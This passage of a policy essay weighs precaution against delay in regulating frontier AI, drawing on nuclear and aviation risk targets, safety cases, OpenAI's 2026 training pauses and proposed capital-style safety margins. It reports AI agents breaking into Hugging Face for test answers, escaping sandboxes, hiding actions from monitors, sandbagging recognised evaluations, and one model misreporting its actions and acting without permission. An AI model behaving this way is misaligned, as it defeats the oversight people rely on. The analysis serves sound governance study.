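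William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only in special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and people must be willing to pay without limit to avoid a minute chance of losing everything. Societies do not behave like that, since governments spend only modest sums on looking for asteroids. If the possible loss has a limit, the cost is no longer infinite. Weitzman accepted that an analyst could set a limit, using something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation, but the answer would then depend heavily on that limit. Trout's training fee has the same problem, because it could be $113 billion or $10 million depending on the price that officials put on extinction. Nordhaus's reply refutes the claim that the cost must be infinite, but it does not help a regulator whose result depends mainly on the figure that is hardest to know.

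Tiny probabilities cause similar trouble. If an official guesses that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity, no evidence could show that one in a trillion was a better guess, yet the lower figure would make the expected harm a thousand times smaller. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over a wallet, and the victim reasons that even a minute chance of the reward is worth the money. A decision rule is bad if a large enough claimed reward or harm can justify any action.

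The objection is weaker against people who think the danger is likely. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), many experts put the chance that future AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) mentions an Anthropic employee who gave odds of more than 10 per cent in September 2026. These estimates are also opinions, but they are not tiny probabilities chosen to make a large loss count.

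*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers sceptics by citing the many leading experts who signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures are evidence of serious concern but do not give a probability. A regulator can rely less on opinion by asking for evidence of how the harm would happen, such as tests in which a model gives accurate help with making a pathogen, because other people can repeat those tests.

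### Whether there is only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most extreme case for prevention in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity. The first system strong enough to do so will differ from those in ways that matter, so the methods may fail on it. If they do, nobody will be left to correct them. Engineers normally need many failures to make a new technology safe, but here they would have to succeed on the first attempt.

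The conclusion follows if the change from weak to strong systems is sharp and if the weaker systems teach little about the stronger ones. Someone who expects most failures to stay bounded would deny both, arguing that capability rises in small steps, that people meet each kind of bad behaviour first in a system they can switch off, and that older, trusted systems help to watch newer ones. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for each side. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still containable, and their makers learned of a type of failure in time to work on it. But the agents were trying to get test answers, which reveals little about how a system trying to escape would behave.

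The one-attempt claim also weakens the argument for a short delay. If people learn so little from weaker systems, a year of testing them will not reveal the danger, so waiting loses most of its value. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on the value of waiting, because they regard disaster as almost certain with present methods. At that probability, never releasing the model in the example is better than releasing it now or after an uninformative year. People who put the chance at 5 per cent cannot use the same argument to reach that conclusion.

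### What precaution costs

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing is risky too. For example, banning AI systems that design drugs would protect people from misuse but leave patients without the drugs. Some opponents of AI rules have reasoned similarly. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risk, because the benefits are certain and experts disagree about the danger.

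Sunstein accepts that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" when a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can work out its probability, provided regulators choose the cheapest way to achieve that margin. His objection is therefore about which precautions to take and does not justify taking none.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to count the benefits that delay would cost. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average and would have 1,400 with superintelligence. If x is the chance that building it kills everyone, it lengthens the average life when:

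(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall from 97 to 33 per cent. Adding up expected years also ignores how they are shared. By the same calculation, a plan certain to kill 97 people in every 100 would be acceptable, because the other three would gain 1,400 years each. Bostrom also counts only people alive now, and giving weight to future generations would justify much longer delays.

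Even on his assumptions, rushing is not always the best choice in the model. When safety work reduces the risk over time, the best delay is often a few years. He suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

In the example with the weights, a competitor might publish a model with the same hidden danger while the developer was testing its own. Waiting and learning would then be worth 6.65 minus 7.5 times the chance that the competitor did so, which is still better than releasing now unless that chance is above 55 per cent. The mere possibility of a rival release is therefore not a good reason to hurry, though near-certainty would be.

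If the leading country's government wanted to delay for much longer than a year, it would need its closest rival's agreement. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leader is four to eight months ahead and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

### Three possible conclusions

Someone who accepts the one-attempt claim, or thinks no test can separate safe models from dangerous ones, will want wholly preventive oversight of the most advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes postponing superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, possibly for decades. It concedes that the world would lose useful AI capabilities and that enforcement could help authoritarian governments, though it considers the present course worse in that respect. The AI Futures Project wants to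 delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The main weakness of these proposals is that delay would hurt everyone even if the danger turned out to be small or easy to manage.

At the other extreme, a regulator could rely on buffers in every case, using insurance and liability and improving the rules after each failure. This would be right if Cases C and D were so improbable, or preventive rules so clumsy, that prevention did more harm than good. But anyone who thinks Case C has even a one-in-a-thousand chance each year has to explain how to handle 14 billion dollars a year of expected harm that no buffer covers. And a regulator that is wrong about Case D will have no later chance to learn from the mistake and correct it.

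The remaining option is to require prevention only for models that could cause unrecoverable harm, and to rely on financial buffers for everything else. Anderljung and colleagues propose something close to this. They would ask developers of the most capable models for risk assessments and outside scrutiny before release, and would apply lighter standards to other AI systems. They also discuss licences. Shavell's four considerations and Taleb's limits on precaution both support this division.

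Its weak point is deciding which models belong in the stricter group before anyone knows what they can do. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition is not precise enough for a law and suggest starting with models trained using very large amounts of computing power. That threshold will include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones that developers trained more efficiently.

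Of the three, prevention for the unrecoverable group has the best support, because its mistakes are easier to correct. A regulator who wrongly holds back a model can release it later, though the benefits will arrive late or go to a rival, whereas one who wrongly allows a release may have no chance to correct the mistake. This argument holds only if the regulator would relax a mistaken rule, so each restriction should specify in advance what evidence would justify lifting it. The restrictions also have to cover models still in development, like the one behind the main intrusion at Hugging Face.

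## Setting limits and learning before a disaster

If nobody could pay for a harm, a regulator has to decide in advance what probability of it to accept. No industry reduces that probability to zero, so nuclear and aviation regulators set a tolerable maximum and ask companies to show that their designs stay within it.

### How small a chance is small enough

In 1986 the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's existing risk of sudden accidental death. In practice, it uses simpler targets for each reactor. Core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to break down, should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactive material no more than once in 100,000 years.

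If all 95 reactors in the American insurance scheme only just met the first target, the country would have one core damage accident a century on average. Commercial reactors worldwide have a worse record, with five cases of severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. One was at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

Confirming the target from a clean record would take 30,000 reactor-years, or more than 300 years for the American reactors. Engineers calculate the figure instead. They list the events that could start an accident and follow each one through the systems that should stop it. Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid once in 20 years, its emergency generators then fail once in 500 times, and staff fail to restore power in time once in 10:

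1/20 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 a year

The total for all such sequences is the reactor's estimated risk. Staff test generators and pumps regularly, so the individual figures are fairly reliable. Multiplying them is less reliable, because one cause can defeat several defences. At Fukushima an earthquake cut the power lines, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators.

Aviation regulators are stricter. They require any failure that would destroy a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour. They started from a rate of about one fatal accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. The regulators divided that rate among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic faults, which left one in a billion for each. They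 also forbid designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault.

Regulators do not apply the one-in-a-billion figure to software errors, because nobody can test a program for billions of hours. Instead, they specify how strictly a manufacturer must write, review and test a program, depending on how much harm a fault could do. This protects passengers only if the manufacturer judges the harm correctly. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control program that relied on a single sensor. Boeing underestimated the program's danger, and 346 people died in two crashes.

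Some researchers want similar figures for AI. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether it could set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly would have stopped the work if the chance had been above about three in a million. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced system. Compton's colleagues could work from measured nuclear reactions, but no comparable measurements exist for AI.

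In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a more practical approach. Companies would decide how much risk is tolerable, use that to choose which capabilities are too dangerous without extra safeguards, and then base decisions mainly on those capabilities. A tester can check whether a model gives accurate help with a pathogen, but not whether its yearly risk is one in 10,000.

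In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further by proposing a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. It would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can spot bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

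Perplexity is easy to measure, and developers could compare it if they all used the same texts. But two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do as agents, because later training teaches them to use tools and pursue long tasks. OpenAI would therefore use perplexity alongside other tests.

### Why nobody can check the figure for a frontier model

The nuclear calculation needs a list of the ways an accident could happen, measured failure rates, and some knowledge of which failures tend to occur together. Nobody has these for a frontier model. New capabilities can create ways to cause harm that nobody listed, and a person who wants to misuse a model will look for ways the testers missed.

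Testing the whole system does not solve this, because passing the tests is evidence only about the model tested, under the test conditions. Models can also recognise tests, and Mehta cites experiments in which they deliberately did worse on evaluations they recognised.

Developers rely on several defences at once, but these protect much less if a single weakness can defeat them all. Suppose training leaves a model with a 1 per cent chance of attempting something dangerous, the sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) fails to contain 1 per cent of attempts, and the monitoring misses 1 per cent. If the failures are unconnected, all three occur together once in a million times. If one weakness defeats all three once in 1,000 times, the combined risk is about one in 1,000, and better results on each separate test would hardly change it.

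Such shared weaknesses are plausible because a model good at breaking out of a sandbox may also be good at disabling a monitor. In October 2026, outside investigators METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A tolerable probability is still useful because a regulator can require the developer to explain which assumptions make the risk that low. Other people can then challenge those assumptions.

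### Safety cases

Engineers call such an explanation a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain required one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. That year Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible, and that a safety case would ideally conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

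On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

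The documents would cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague from outside the team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, which the team would have to answer. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could veto the run, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The run would stop automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time.

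These rules would have helped in July, when the people handling an outage did not understand messages that colleagues had seen in May. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls them far better than current practice but worries that a list of known problems will miss unknown ones. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, since only senior managers hold them now.

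By November OpenAI had filled the first gap, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company also trains its frontier models without live internet access.

Preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because its preparers assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of successful flying. An AI developer with a clean record of a few years could make the same mistake more easily.

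Outsiders can reduce this danger if they have enough access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people in the company for four months to examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. The assessors also cannot stop a training run.

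### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems, and its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff should then stop the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

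An hour is much better than the 68 days between the first unauthorised message and the alert that led OpenAI to its agents, but the hour starts only when the monitoring detects something.

The next pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit. Training resumed on 1 October. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they reported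 their own findings three weeks later.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the pause. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it more often went ahead without the user's permission or turned to outside tools that might be unsafe. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer withholding a finished model because of its behaviour. OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling it, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and already on sale, and the company hopes to train later models from the same base.

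In each case, the company that stood to gain from continuing decided when to stop and restart. From 2023, Anthropic tried to remove some of that discretion by promising to pause training if its safeguards were not ready for a more dangerous model. In February 2026, it replaced the promise with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

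The change is understandable, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. But a close race is also when a company most needs a binding promise. Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training that August, though without the promise, the decision was left to whoever was in charge at the time.

### Who can order a company to stop

In an accord signed at the White House on 29 September, six technology companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Binding laws give governments somewhat more power, mostly once a model is public.

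| Stage | OpenAI's own check, late 2026 | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Safety case, with a veto for each senior reviewer | The EU requires risk assessments for the largest general-purpose models; no American AI law lets an official stop a run |
| Internal use | Safety review | California receives summaries of developers' risk assessments but cannot forbid the use |
| Public release | Another safety review | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model; China requires a security assessment of many public services first |

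China's assessments come closest to a licence, but they largely cover the content a service might generate for the public. The European Commission does not approve models in advance. California can fine a developer that breaks SB 53 up to 1 million dollars per violation, which is less than Anthropic's average revenue per half hour in the third quarter of 2026, but the law does not let officials block a model.

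American courts may have more power than the AI laws give officials. In September Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until outsiders had approved its safeguards. Some lawyers doubt that the request is compatible with the constitutional protection of speech. Even if it succeeded, the judge would be ruling on only one company and would have no permanent staff to test models.

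Research models that a company never sells are the least regulated, as Mehta points out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European laws, covers released models but covers internal ones only in some cases, for risks from getting around oversight. An inspector who can order a delay before training or internal use would therefore add more than another rule about release.

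### Safety margins that are not money

Mehta's plan, based on the Basel III bank rules, sets such conditions by formula. A company would score each model it uses internally on three measures, and poor scores would lead to tighter controls.

Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computation used in training. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry.

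Mehta's example is a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, so its score is 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, its autonomy might be as high as 0.85 and its reach 0.25. Mehta uses those higher figures, so a company that reveals less gets a worse score. In this case the score rises to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the strictest group, starting at 5 × 10²⁵.

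Cumulative red-team hours are the total time people have spent trying to make the model misbehave. These hours count for less if the testers depend on the company or have little access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
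| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,680** | | | **588** |

The alignment robustness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, for example in long tasks or when users try to trick it. The strictest group requires a score of at least 0.75 and at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing. The model in the example scores 0.62 and also falls short on testing hours.

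The company would then have to cut the model off from most of the network and stop it from writing code into systems that feed the company's products. It could not give the model more users or tools until independent evaluators had examined it. All the numbers are illustrative, and Mehta would calibrate them in a pilot.

The company needs another 412 weighted hours. The government institute could supply them in 412 hours with full access to the model, but would need 1,030 with its present access, so the company has a reason to give it more access. One weakness is that the company could instead have its own team work another 1,373 hours, without involving any outsider. Mehta would give less weight to repeated tests of the same thing, but requiring a minimum number of independent hours would be a simpler fix.

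Mehta proposes tightening requirements for everyone during capability surges, much as bank regulators can demand more capital during a credit boom. A model that crossed a dangerous threshold in a test would face stricter controls at once.

The proposal lists seven ways the system could fail.

| Failure | Main remedies proposed |
|---|---|
| Companies win over their regulators | Waiting periods before officials join a developer; government experts who can check claims |
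| The government misuses the reports, for example for surveillance | Legal limits on the use of data; expiry dates for the powers |
| Compliance costs drive out small developers | Duties that grow with a model's capability |
| Developers move to countries with weaker rules | Shared minimum standards |
| Rules slow useful research or push it into hiding | Regular cost-benefit reviews; rules only for the frontier |
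| Developers race to pass a milestone before rules tighten, or conceal progress | Gradual changes; audits and penalties |
| Developers improve their scores without reducing the risk | Standard scoring tables; outside audits |

Mehta considers the last of these the most important, and banking shows why. Because banks could choose flattering assumptions in their models, the Basel Committee decided in 2017 that a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 per cent of the standard one. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the bank must use 72.5. Mehta proposes that AI companies publish both their own score and a standard one, so that anyone could see the difference.

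Two problems with compute-at-risk remain even if nobody cheats. A model in a sealed sandbox gets a low score because it has almost no reach, yet the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion was supposed to be isolated. Mehta would set a minimum reach for very capable models, and the July events suggest that it should not be small. Autonomy and reach are also scored relative to the industry's current best, so if every model became twice as autonomous, their autonomy scores would not change, although the danger would have grown.

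These margins absorb mistakes about a model before anyone gets hurt, but they do nothing for victims afterwards. If the example model turns out to be more autonomous than its makers thought, the tighter isolation may still hold it. The margins are less general than a bank's capital, because a sandbox stops only some kinds of escape, while capital absorbs a loss of 5 whatever caused it. A bank can also see from its accounts that its capital has fallen from 8 to 3, but OpenAI learned how little margin its sandboxes had only when its own agents got through them.

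### Measuring how close an accident came

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes somebody realised what was wrong and closed a second valve. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the fuel was undamaged.

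Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, wrote memos urging the company to warn other operators not to cut back the cooling too soon, but the company never sent the warning. On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck at Three Mile Island, where another Babcock & Wilcox reactor was running at almost full power. The operators made the same mistake, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the fuel melted.

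Later that year the NRC set up a programme to look for such precursors. Its analysts calculate how likely a real event was to lead to core damage, given the defences that remained. They count the event as a precursor if the probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000.

Precursor analysis provides evidence even in years without a meltdown. If American reactors have ten precursors in a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, the expected number of accidents is 0.001 in 95 reactor-years, or about one per 95,000 reactor-years. This rough estimate omits dangers that produced no precursors that year, but a regulator can compare it with the previous year's estimate without waiting for 300 accident-free years.

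AI regulators could start collecting records of incidents now. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so there is plenty to study. Nobody can yet estimate how likely each incident was to lead to something far worse, because no one has a tested list of the steps between a sandbox escape and a catastrophe. Analysts could at least record which defences failed and how many were left. Mowshowitz suggests counting an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it, which follows the same logic as the NRC's method.

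### Who has to report an AI incident

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours from January 2027. Most of the Californian categories apply only if somebody has been harmed. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July intrusion might have qualified, but the 1977 Davis-Besse incident, in which operators misread an accurate instrument, involved no comparable deception.

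European rules go further than the two state laws, which require a report only after somebody is hurt. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days.

A report to one office would not have prevented Three Mile Island, because other plants needed the warning. Mehta therefore proposes that a government clearing house pass reports to standing teams for areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It could also detect when the same trick worked on two companies' models, a pattern neither company would see alone. The American agencies that would run it have no power to demand reports, so it would start as a voluntary pilot.

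Companies may hide incidents that could lead to fines or lawsuits. Allen, who writes about AI insurance for CSIS, proposes an AI incident database modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run that system since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The idea works well for near misses but less well when someone is harmed, because victims need the evidence that a confidential system would withhold.

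### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Near misses teach little about dangers that have given no warning. In AI Frontiers, Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and two co-authors propose a substitute. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 version, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

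Since 2017, insurers have had to take part unless they earn less than 10 million dollars from the relevant policies, and at least 90 per cent respond. Losses from one modelled attack on nuclear plants exceeded 240 billion dollars, more than twice the terrorism programme's yearly payment limit. The programme costs the government between 4 and 7 million dollars a year.

For AI, the Treasury could describe the electricity failure in Case B and ask every insurer which of its customers would file claims. The answers would show which insurers depended on the same few models, which no single company can see from its own accounts. Carpenter and his co-authors add that working through a scenario leads people to think of countermeasures, some of which they could adopt immediately. A 7 million dollar exercise on Case C would pay for itself if it reduced that case's expected harm of 14 billion dollars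 a year by one part in 2,000.

The exercise estimates the size of a loss, not its probability. It also leaves out uninsured losses, so it would understate the losses from a pandemic. Carpenter and his co-authors accept that AI disasters may spread much further than a bomb in one city. They also argue that underwriters would discourage exaggerated fears, but that may be true only of familiar kinds of loss.

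### How prevention fails

Companies keep voluntary limits only as long as they can withstand the competitive disadvantage. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latest models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says the leading developers are locked in a race without any settled science of safe development. OpenAI says that its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Altman insists that pacing is not the same as stopping, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

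Shared rules would spread the burden of setting limits among developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for early 2027, but developers that stay outside could gain from the members' restraint. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's request for mandatory national safety rules based on capability, which would bind companies that don't volunteer. OpenAI has a commercial interest in rules it already follows, so legislators should examine the details of its proposal before accepting it.

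Binding rules can weaken too, especially when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. In late 2001 the NRC wanted reactors like the one at Davis-Besse, where the 1977 warning had occurred, checked for cracks by the end of the year, but it let the plant keep running until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced the delay. Analysts later put the chance of core damage that year at about 6 in 1,000.

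If a decade passes without a catastrophe, voters can hardly tell whether the yearly risk was 1 per cent or good oversight had cut it to 0.1 per cent. They can see the cost of the oversight much more easily.

Mehta thinks rules are more likely to survive changes of government if they visibly relax when progress slows. That may keep companies' support, but slower progress does not make existing models safer. Regulators could also publish near misses every year to show the public what the rules are catching. California must start publishing anonymised summaries of its incident reports in 2027, but its law leaves out most near misses, so a summary with few incidents could make a dangerous year look safe.
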